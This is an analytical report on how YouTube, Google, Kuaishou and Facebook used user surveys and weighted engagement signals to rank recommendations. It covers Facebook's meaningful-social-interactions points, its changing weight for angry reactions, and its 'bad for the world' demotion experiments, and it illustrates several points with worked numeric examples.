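In January 2017 YouTube added a model of satisfaction to its recommendations. The change became public late that year, when Reuters reported it. YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". YouTube used the answers to predict which videos other people would rank among their best, and it put less emphasis on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons,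 which people press for varying reasons. Its chief goal was still to maximise viewing time, so in terms of the four levels of objective, it had changed its value function but not its topline objective.

Goodrow's 2021 post for YouTube calls the measure "valued watchtime". YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching it only if they give it four or five. It then asks why they chose that rating, for example whether a highly rated video was inspiring or meaningful.

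To see what this could change, suppose YouTube scored the three invented videos from the discussion of watch time by multiplying the minutes it expects someone to watch by the chance of a high rating.

| Video | Expected minutes | Chance of four or five stars | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man talking about the fight | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Footage of the fight | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
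| Compilation that the viewer later regrets watching | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The footage now ranks first. The compilation would rank above it if the compilation's chance of a high rating rose above about 29%, because people watch the compilation for much longer.

Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a video is true. Goodrow told Reuters that he would love it if the new measure pushed down videos claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, but "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". A viewer who called such a video one of the week's best would lead YouTube to recommend it more. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer and a critic of the company, said, "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth." YouTube eventually dealt with this by letting quality scores overrule both engagement and survey predictions, so a flat-earth video can lose its place in recommendations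 even if its viewers love it.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

A platform has survey answers for only a tiny share of the videos it has to rank. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) explains how Google filled this gap for a large, unnamed recommender system.

The system shows surveys uniformly to all users and asks each about an item from their recent history. Users answer about 2% of them. In Google's data, response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher, so a model trained directly on the answers would give too much weight to satisfied viewers.

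Google corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom reply. Suppose it sends 10,000 surveys to fans of a topic and 10,000 to casual viewers. Fans reply 3% of the time and give 4.6 stars on average, while casual viewers reply 1% of the time and give 3.8. The plain average of the 400 answers is 4.4, because three quarters of them come from fans. Weighting each answer by 1 divided by the chance of a reply makes a casual viewer's answer count three times as much as a fan's and lowers the average to 4.2, the correct figure for two groups of equal size.

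The same weights go into training. The model adjusts itself to make this total as small as possible:

total error = Σ (s − ŝ)² / p

Here s is the rating someone gave, ŝ is the model's prediction of it, p is the estimated chance that this person would answer a survey about this item in that situation, and the sum runs over all answers received. A second output of the same neural network estimates p and is trained on every survey shown, answered or not. Both outputs use facts about the user (such as favourite topics and recent activity), the item (its topic, age and popularity) and the context (the device and the time of day).

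Very small values of p would let a handful of answers dominate, so Christakopoulou and colleagues limited the weights. This makes training more stable but leaves some of the bias. In tests on past data, the corrected model predicted better for the people least likely to respond and no worse for the others. When they used it to rank recommendations for live users, dissatisfying experiences fell overall, and most among people who rarely answered surveys.

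The correction only accounts for differences between people who reply and people who don't if those differences show up in the data, such as the one between fans and casual viewers. If the model has identical data on two casual viewers and only the happier one answers, the correction gives that answer more weight, and the unhappy viewer's opinion is still missing.

Once trained, the model can estimate how any user would answer the survey about any item. YouTube checks its model by holding back some survey responses from training and comparing them with its predictions. A platform must then decide how much weight to give the predicted answer relative to predicted clicks and time spent.

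### Inside YouTube's ranking system

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019) describes the system that ranked suggestions for people already watching a YouTube video. The system made several predictions about each of a few hundred candidate videos. The paper divides these into engagement objectives, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction objectives, such as likes, dismissals and ratings.

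The paper's "satisfaction" is broader than survey answers and includes likes, which this report counts as engagement. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that YouTube predicts survey responses and ranks by them, but the paper is less explicit. It lists ratings among the things the system predicts, and mentions survey responses as a measure of how well the live system performs.

Predicting many things with one neural network raises a problem. Such networks usually pass all the data through the same lower layers, which works well if the tasks are similar. If they are only weakly related, improving one prediction can make another worse. Zhao and colleagues instead used several small networks, called experts, and let each prediction draw on them in its own proportions. For prediction k, the combined output is

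fₖ(x) = gₖ₁(x) · f₁(x) + gₖ₂(x) · f₂(x) + … + gₖₙ(x) · fₙ(x)

Here x is the processed data about the viewer, the video and the situation, f₁ to fₙ are the outputs of the n experts, and gₖ₁ to gₖₙ are the shares that prediction k takes from each. The shares add up to 1, and the system learns them from the data. After training, some engagement predictions shared several experts, while the satisfaction predictions tended to rely heavily on a small subset. This is indirect evidence that clicks and satisfaction depend on partly different patterns.

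The system also corrects for position. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a model trained on clicks partly learns what the old ranking put there. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that takes a video's position and the device type as inputs. During training, the system adds this network's output to the main network's, so the side network can account for clicks due to position. When the system ranks new videos, it treats position as missing. In a live test, this raised engagement by 0.24%. Giving the main network position as an extra input changed engagement by −0.07%, and training the network to ignore position changed it by +0.01%.

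Finally, the system combines the predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that staff tune by hand. Zhao and colleagues don't print the formula, but the usual form raises each prediction to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The table of valued minutes uses this form with both weights at 1. If the weight on the rating falls to 0.5, the compilation scores 1.20 × √0.20 ≈ 0.54 and the footage 0.50 × √0.70 ≈ 0.42, so the compilation ranks first again. The order changes at a rating weight of about 0.7.

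YouTube tested the expert networks on live users. It measured engagement by time spent watching recommended videos, and satisfaction by ratings in user surveys. Changes are relative to a smaller, ordinary shared network, and the number of multiplications indicates each network's size.

| Network | Multiplications | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shared layers | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
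| Ordinary shared layers, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

The networks with experts did better on both measures at either size. But the larger ordinary network achieved about three fifths of the best gain in satisfaction, so much of the improvement came from size alone. More importantly, the test compared ways of making the predictions. Nothing in the description suggests that any group of users went without the satisfaction objectives, so the 3.07% can't be read as the benefit of ranking by satisfaction. The test also didn't measure whether people returned to YouTube more often.

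### How good the predictions are

Predicting what someone will say about a video is difficult. At a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with people's actual answers, although better results were possible in some cases. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. At 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers.

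Even a model this weak can noticeably improve a feed, because a ranking system picks a few videos from hundreds and doesn't need to be right about each one. If predictions and survey answers followed a normal distribution, the video with the highest prediction out of 300 would, on average, get an answer about 0.6 standard deviations better than a randomly chosen video. With a perfect predictor, the difference would be about 2.9. The weak model would still be wrong about many individual videos, and it can be worse for some subjects and users than for others. Several platforms reported that the same model performed differently on cats and on politics, and that they might need extra surveys to fill the gaps.

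People tend to give generous ratings in surveys. Workshop participants said it was hard to get anything other than a four or a five on a five-point scale. This weakens any measure that counts both as a success, as valued watchtime does, because it separates good videos from poor ones but not excellent videos from passable ones. One remedy is to offer more favourable options. By 2018 a YouTube survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which gave viewers four degrees of approval to choose from. The earlier survey had placed "about average" in the middle.

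Small changes in wording can also change what a survey measures. Participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post made the respondent angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They found similar differences between asking whether someone liked a post and asking whether it was good for the world, a question Facebook later used. Facebook's questions from 2015 and 2016 could easily favour different posts. Someone might want to see a friend's holiday photo, find it uninformative, and still prefer it to a viral video. Since none of these answers is the true one, the company partly decides what the feed should be for when it chooses a question.

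Despite these problems, five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they were already using surveys about individual items. Meta later built models based on such surveys for Reels, its short videos.

### Who gets asked

The best argument for surveys is that engagement data have a worse sampling problem. Facebook found in 2015 that 5% of its users did 85% of the hiding, which is more than 100 times as many hides per person as everyone else. A small group of them hid almost every story they saw, including ones they had liked or commented on. Oremus calls these people "superhiders" and reports that they used the hide button to mark posts as read, much as people archive email.

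Tas and Wang (2015), in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”*, announced that Facebook would give less weight to hides by "superhiders", people who hide an unusually large number of posts. Facebook had to discover this habit before it could correct for it. A random survey avoids the problem because superhiders can't volunteer extra answers.

This advantage depends on what the platform samples. If it picks users at random, everyone has an equal chance of being surveyed. If it picks views at random, someone who watches ten times as many videos receives about ten times as many questions, and heavy users again supply most of the data. The platform can adjust for this bias because it knows how much each person watches.

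Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video platform, now gets less than one survey answer for every 10,000 video views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click. The question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. By then people have seen enough to judge the video, but Kuaishou rarely gets answers about videos people reject at once.

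Survey answers are so few that the far more plentiful clicks and viewing times outweigh them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues train a small separate set of parameters on the answers, then use the result to adjust the main ranking model as new answers arrive. In live tests this improved Kuaishou's satisfaction measures, and the company now uses it in its main product. They also found that people interacted more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called dissatisfying. This overlap between behaviour and survey answers helps explain why a model can partly predict one from the other.

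Platforms can also use survey answers to interpret a particular person's engagement. Oremus reported that Facebook's ranking in 2015 gave everyone's likes the same value, and that hides by superhiders were a rare case in which a negative signal was treated differently depending on the person. By 2021 YouTube was weighting signals differently for different viewers. If someone shares everything they watch, including videos they rate one or two stars, YouTube gives their shares little weight.

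## Facebook reweights reactions, comments and shares, 2017–2020

By 2017 Facebook was using predicted survey answers in its ranking, but people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. In January 2018 the company changed its feed's goal to meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted count of reactions, comments, shares and messages. Facebook used surveys to help choose the first weights, and its employees spent much of the next three years arguing about how to correct them.

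### Well-being and falling comments

Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users even if they spent less time on Facebook. According to The New York Times' *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share* (2018), he wanted to reduce "passive content", meaning videos and articles that people only watch or read. A month earlier, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had summarised research that linked talking with close friends online to better well-being. In that research, broadcasting status updates was not enough, and people had to interact one-on-one.

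In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) described the practical result as more posts from friends and family and less unpaid material from publishers and brands.

Facebook also wanted to reverse a fall in engagement, a motive it publicised less. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that used documents leaked by Frances Haugen, Hagey and Horwitz described employees' alarm as comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017. Original posts, such as a paragraph and a photo about the death of a dog, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped this. Employees feared that people would eventually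 stop using Facebook. Its teams never fully worked out the cause, but they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of it.

The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But making people feel better and getting more comments call for different measures of success, and Facebook chose to count interactions.

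Time spent on Facebook fell before the meaningful social interactions (MSI) change could have affected it. Facebook (2018) announced with its results for the last quarter of 2017 that it had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes per daily user, in part by showing fewer viral videos. WGBH (2018) put the decline at roughly 5% and noted that daily users still rose from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion. Facebook could evidently give up some viewing time without immediately losing users overall, although new users may have offset some departures.

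### How Facebook set the points

The team had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (CNN Business, 2021), Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The points assigned to each interaction therefore partly reflected how much it encouraged people to keep posting.

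These were the main values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

To count as significant, a comment needed at least five different tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A message or reshare could also qualify if it included a photo or video. For events, Metz reports 15 points for an RSVP, whereas Hagey and Horwitz report 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

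A post with 100 likes would earn 100 points. One with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 significant comments would earn 10 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 210 points from a quarter as many interactions. The five comments would account for 150 of those points, whether they were condolences or insults.

The result can depend on how close the people interacting are to each other. If the interactions on the second post were all between members of the same group, it would earn 105 points and still beat 100 likes from friends, assuming that friends' likes count in full. If they were between strangers, it would earn only 63. The multipliers did lower the scores of public quarrels, but a significant comment from a stranger was still worth 9 points, nine times as much as a friend's like.

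The point system fits poorly with the survey. Respondents found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction, but points varied 30-fold by type, and the multipliers Metz reports reduce them by about two thirds at most. A reshare with enough added text earned 30 points, although many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared. They saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

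Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document described no questions about the content people posted or the comments they might leave on others' posts. Facebook asked people about comments on their own posts, but also applied the answers to comments on other people's posts. Someone may treasure a long comment on a photo of their new baby without wanting to see more articles that provoke long comments from strangers.

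### Points are not ranking weights

The points measured whether the feed was succeeding. MSI adds up interactions that have already happened, so Facebook can compare totals for two groups of users and decide which version of the feed to release. The value function, which sorts the feed, uses predicted interactions, and the weights that produce the most MSI may differ from the points. For example, if Facebook predicts comments less accurately than likes, the best weight on a predicted comment may be well under 30 times the weight on a like.

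Facebook (2021) explained in an engineering post that it decides how to weigh each prediction using surveys about which actions people find more meaningful and worth their time. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, a directory of the leaked documents by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists under separate titles notes on changes to the "MSI metric" and a launch that used the predicted chance of an angry reaction to adjust "ranking levers".

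News reports often give a single set of weights for the Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric and the ranking formula, which are easy to confuse because some of their weights matched. For example, an emoji reaction earned five points in MSI and counted as five likes in the ranking formula.

### A different mix of engagement

Facebook kept ranking by engagement after it adopted MSI, but it changed how much each kind of engagement counted. Mosseri's announcement acknowledged that Facebook already ranked by likes, comments and reshares, and a spokeswoman later gave Metz the same reason for saying that MSI was not a "sea change." Mosseri told CNN in 2018 that Facebook had been slightly overvaluing the time people spent and undervaluing their interactions with one another. Under MSI, comments counted for more and passively watching a video counted for less.

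The surveys affected this mix only indirectly. When Facebook added star ratings in 2016, it used them to predict how much each person would want to see each story. The MSI survey instead helped set a common weight for comments, so a post that started a long, miserable argument could score as high as one that started a long, happy conversation. Facebook called the total "meaningful", but it did not distinguish between the two.

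Haugen's lawyers used this in a complaint to the US securities regulator, Gizmodo reported. They said Zuckerberg had misled investors by announcing that Facebook would emphasise MSI over engagement. His announcement made a narrower claim, that he expected time spent and "some measures of engagement" to go down, which left room for others to go up. But a reader could easily have missed that Facebook hoped for more comments.

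Mosseri wrote that Facebook would keep demoting engagement bait (posts that ask people to react, comment or share), but publishers could still provoke arguments without asking for comments.

### What the company's tests found

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked at first. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, time spent fell as Facebook had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including daily users and revenue.

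The same note lists an increase in the time people spent looking at their News Feeds, which seems to contradict the fall in the Journal's account. Both could be right if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, but neither report gives the figures needed to check this.

The gains were also uneven. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. It could make up the loss by recommending more videos, even though MSI was meant to counter passive viewing. By the end of September it had chosen a mixture of MSI and video for 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

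Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook holdout test in which meaningful social interactions (MSI) ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If that is a relative increase and 20% of people would otherwise have chosen the top answer, MSI raised the share to 20.1%. The effects on satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who mattered to the user were barely statistically significant or not significant, even with large samples.

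Facebook's stated reason for the change was to improve general well-being. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between those with the new ranking and a holdout group that kept the old ranking for six months. The sample was large enough that, if half the respondents were in the holdout, the survey would probably have detected a difference as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. A smaller holdout would have made the survey somewhat less sensitive, but a large benefit to the average user over six months is still unlikely.

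Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Satisfaction had risen slightly in one test, but as with the clickbait demotions, a holdout test can miss the effect of publishers changing what they write, since both groups see the new posts. The summer surveys asked people to compare their feeds with the past, so they could pick up a decline that everyone shared. They could also pick up the effects of unrelated events, so they don't establish that MSI was the cause.

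Giving more weight to posts from close connections did help. According to an internal memo, these posts were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than material from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz write that the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

### Publishers and parties adapt

Mosseri had told Pages that their reach might fall, especially if people rarely reacted to their posts or commented on them. Many news sites did lose readers. Comscore figures in the Journal report show that traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart in the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months. These figures cover traffic from all sources, so Facebook may not account for all of each fall.

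Publishers could regain some reach by provoking comments. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain about the success of a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. If all the comments were long enough to count as significant, they alone would earn as many points as 480,000 likes, or 144,000 after the discount for strangers. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals had trouble reaching users, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

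Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own analysis supported his claim. Metz describes a November 2018 memo whose author found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The author also checked 13 other popular publishers and domains, and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, and a controversial subject could attract both clicks and angry comments, but a publisher might still rely on it when choosing what to post next.

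In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported hearing similar complaints from European political parties. The social media team of one Polish party, which the report did not name, estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

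The parties' accounts are useful evidence about incentives, but parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. A Washington Post report from Warsaw, reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021), compared their accounts with outside data, which supported the complaint about what the feed rewarded. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, found that negative posts by major Polish parties became more likely to get many shares after 2018. Before then, a mix of positive and negative posts had done well.

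The evidence on how the parties responded is weaker. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski examined only official pages, and much of the political conflict took place elsewhere. Law and Justice's attacks on LGBT "ideology", for example, did not appear on its main page. The data therefore don't rule out the 80% estimate, but they give little reason to think every party made the same shift.

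Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a 2022 study of local party pages in the United States. Shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones on Facebook after the change, but engagement with Republican pages did not rise in the same way on Twitter. This difference makes a general rise in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, though the researchers acknowledged that they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm. Some Republicans thought the changes were hurting them. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told the Journal that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos.

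Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever the site is popular. Zuckerberg added that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. These are reasonable answers to the charge that Facebook set out to divide people or was the main cause of their divisions, but they don't address the parties' narrower complaint that attacks now spread further than policy.

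### The angry reaction

In 2017 Facebook started counting each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes in its ranking formula. Employees debated this small part of the formula for years. According to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post report by Merrill and Oremus (2021), Facebook weighted reactions heavily because choosing an emoji takes an extra step, which seemed to show that a post had made a stronger impression. Facebook also tended to give high weights to new features that it wanted people to use. It told Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

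A screenshot in Nieman Lab (2021) shows that one employee asked early on whether the weighting would fill the feed with controversial posts. Zuckerberg had encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, but the ranking would then show them more of it.

The weights changed as follows, measured in likes.

| Date | Love, sad | Haha, wow | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
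| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

CBS News cites a January 2020 memo in which the value of an angry reaction dropped directly from 5 to 1.5. The memo may concern meaningful social interactions (MSI) points, which Facebook could change at different times from the ranking weights.

The delay came despite evidence of a problem. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, and anti-vaccine posts. That April Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of them. By July employees were proposing to cut the weights of several reactions, and a later version would have kept "love" and "sad" reactions worth four likes each because they were safer. At the last minute, managers dropped the plan to do this worldwide,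 and an employee later wrote that the company had chosen caution "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Some employees also questioned whether anger should count for less. One called it a "core human emotion", and another thought that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

Further research helped to change the decision by showing that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. The final weight was also partly a matter of presentation. According to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, the team had talked to the communications staff about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Among other corrections at about the same time, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes.

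After Facebook set the angry weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change. This is one of the clearer cases of a platform improving its feed with no measured drawback, although Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the size of the improvement or the length of the test.

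Critics of the Post's report objected to its emphasis on anger. The Cato Institute pointed out that every emoji reaction had the same weight and that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the article could leave readers believing Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. The Post's figures support them. In a typical week, people pressed "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion and "angry" 429 million. If a like earned 1 point and the other two reactions earned 5 each, "angry" would supply less than 2% of the points from those three buttons.

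Facebook favoured strong reactions in general, as the critics say, but totals across the platform are a poor guide to what happened to particular posts. A false story with 1,000 angry reactions got as much credit as a post with 5,000 likes, however many love reactions people gave to wedding photos. Angry reactions were rare, which also helps to explain why Facebook lost so little when it stopped counting them. Most posts had few, and the posts with many were more likely to be ones that Facebook wanted to show less often.

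For the same reason, the change left much of the earlier incentive in place. In the example with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 significant comments, setting angry reactions to zero lowers the total from 210 to 160. The post still outscores a post with 100 likes, because comments count the same whether they are angry or kind.

### Counting the reactions of people further down the chain

Facebook's ranking also estimated how likely people were to comment on or share a post as it passed down a chain of reshares, and it raised posts with higher estimates. Facebook called this "downstream MSI".

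A simplified example with invented scores shows the effect. A viewer's own likely interactions are worth 2.4 points for a cousin's photo and 1.5 for a political post, so the photo ranks first. The viewer has a 1% chance of resharing each. A reshare of the photo would lead to 20 points of interactions among other people, which adds 0.2 to its score, while a reshare of the political post would lead to 300 points, which adds 3. The political post now ranks first, with 4.5 points to the photo's 2.6, although the viewer is less likely to interact with it.

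Giving weight to reshares fit poorly with a policy about friends and family, since people far down a chain of reshares may have no connection with the post's author. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach viewers who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He wrote that false posts could go viral before Facebook had time to catch them.

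Early tests showed that reducing the downstream term for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Cameron and colleagues list the internal announcement, "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health". Facebook uses "civic" to mean political and social subjects.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects, which was already under way in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. After briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea but that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had begun as a measure of whether the feed was good for people. By this point it was also a test that proposals to improve the feed had to pass. A proposal to discourage viral arguments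 would tend to fail that test because those arguments raised MSI.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any system of this kind and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. In 2021, Facebook went further for political posts and removed the weight on predicted comments and shares.

### Why halving a score could fail

To limit the harm from a bad post, Facebook usually demoted it by multiplying its score by a fraction, such as one half. This works if scores are fairly close together. Merrill and Oremus report that the average post scored a few hundred. Halving a score of 300 to 150 is enough to put the post below many others.

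In 2019 a data scientist discovered that posts' scores had no upper limit and that a few were as high as a billion. A demotion that halved a score of a billion would leave 500 million, so the post would still come first in a feed where everything else scored a few hundred. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

Halving a post's score moves it below a rival only if the post started with less than twice the rival's score. Facebook would have to halve a score of a billion 22 times to bring it below 300. It could instead cap scores at 500 before applying the demotion, so that one halving would reduce the same post's score to 250 and rank it below a post with 300.

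Because of the flaw, a classifier could correctly identify a harmful post without affecting where it appeared. The flaw also protected the posts with the most extreme scores, which were the most likely to reach the top of a feed. Very large weights on engagement made such scores easier to reach. To encourage people to broadcast live video, for example, Facebook gave it a weight as high as 600, which helped several low-quality videos go viral extremely fast. Facebook capped that weight at 60 immediately after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

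## Ranking by what users call bad for the world or worth their time, 2019–2021

Changing the weight on comments or angry reactions affects every post that draws them, harmful or not. To demote harmful posts more precisely, Facebook needed to identify them, so in 2019 and 2020 it began asking users whether a post was worth their time and whether it was good or bad for the world. Its earlier surveys had asked how much people wanted to see a story or how informative they found it.

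Gupta explained in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that Facebook had introduced the question "Is this post worth your time?" in 2019 to learn what people thought of a post apart from their immediate reaction to it. The "good for the world" question asks about a post's effect on other people. Someone can enjoy and share a cruel joke about the other party and still admit that it does the world no good. Cunningham and colleagues point out that survey researchers have long used indirect questions to avoid some of the bias in people's answers about themselves. But respondents have to guess how a post affects strangers, whereas they can tell whether it was worth their own time.

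*What on social media is bad for the world?* describes an outside survey in which one in three US adults reported seeing content they considered bad for the world on the platforms they used. Politics was among the subjects they named most often. A feed that demotes whatever people call bad for the world will therefore demote a lot of political content, even if nobody at the company intends it to.

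### The "bad for the world" experiments

In November 2020, Facebook's engineers and data scientists posted the results of a series of experiments to the company's internal network under the title "P(Bad for the World)". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described the results in a New York Times report, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

The team first asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad, which alarmed some employees. An internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues quote found this pattern especially among the top 1 or 2% of posts by reach. The pattern doesn't prove that the ranking favoured harmful posts, because posts with a small reach would look better under almost any ranking. For example, a photo of someone's new kitchen reaches a few dozen friends, who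 are unlikely to think it is bad for the world.

The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. In early tests people saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. In a second experiment, it demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable material in people's feeds than the first version had, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved the second version.

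An example with invented scores suggests why the milder version reduced engagement less. A post that the model predicts users will call bad for the world has a score of 300, and the next three posts have 250, 200 and 100. If Facebook multiplies the first score by 0.2, the post drops to 60 and falls below all three. If it multiplies by 0.8, the post drops to 240 and falls one place. With a multiplier of 0.8, another post can move ahead only if its score is more than 80% of the demoted post's original score, so the predicted engagement in that position falls by less than a fifth. With a multiplier of 0.2, it can fall by almost four fifths.

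Mild demotion has the least effect on the most engaging bad posts, just as halving failed on posts with extreme scores. Those bad posts probably include many of the widely seen posts that had worried employees.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the Times that the company never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to the paper had no authority to make decisions. His statement is compatible with the experiments. The measure that fell in the first test was sessions, a form of retention, and Facebook did launch a version that demoted bad posts. The effect on sessions determined how much objectionable material stayed in the feed, though it was not the only consideration. The Times does not report how much sessions fell or how much either version reduced objectionable posts, so it is impossible to say how much of that reduction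 Facebook gave up or how large a loss of sessions it avoided.

### Why Facebook chose that question

Cunningham and colleagues report a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. They cite the 2023 essay *Ranking by engagement*, which Cunningham also wrote, so the two accounts are not independent. The essay is less specific and describes platforms trying several wordings, comparing the answers with internal measures of quality and of sensitive content, and keeping a question whose answers match, even if it sounds awkward.

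Some evidence supports the claim. Several platforms at the workshop said they had experimented with wording to find questions that correlated with quality measures they already had. A leaked Facebook document also describes the "good for the world" question as meant to support models for demoting posts.

Facebook had a reason to want users, rather than its staff, to make these judgements. In 2016 it was criticised for letting staff help decide which topics to list as "trending", and it then replaced many projects that relied on human judgement with automatic systems. Cunningham writes that in 2020 engineers working on the feed were told to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority", and to talk about what users preferred.

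Testing a survey question before using it is ordinary practice, and people who call a post bad for the world presumably mean it. But how a company chooses the question limits what it can conclude from the answers. Suppose a team tries ten questions and keeps the one whose answers best match its misinformation classifier. The company can't cite that match as independent evidence that users share its view of misinformation, because the team would have dropped the question if users had seemed to disagree.

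### "Worth your time" for political posts

The same essay reports that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". A Facebook test from 2020 seems to contradict this. Cunningham and colleagues report that views of misinformation fell by 12% in 15 days when the company included predicted answers to the "worth your time" question in its ranking of political posts.

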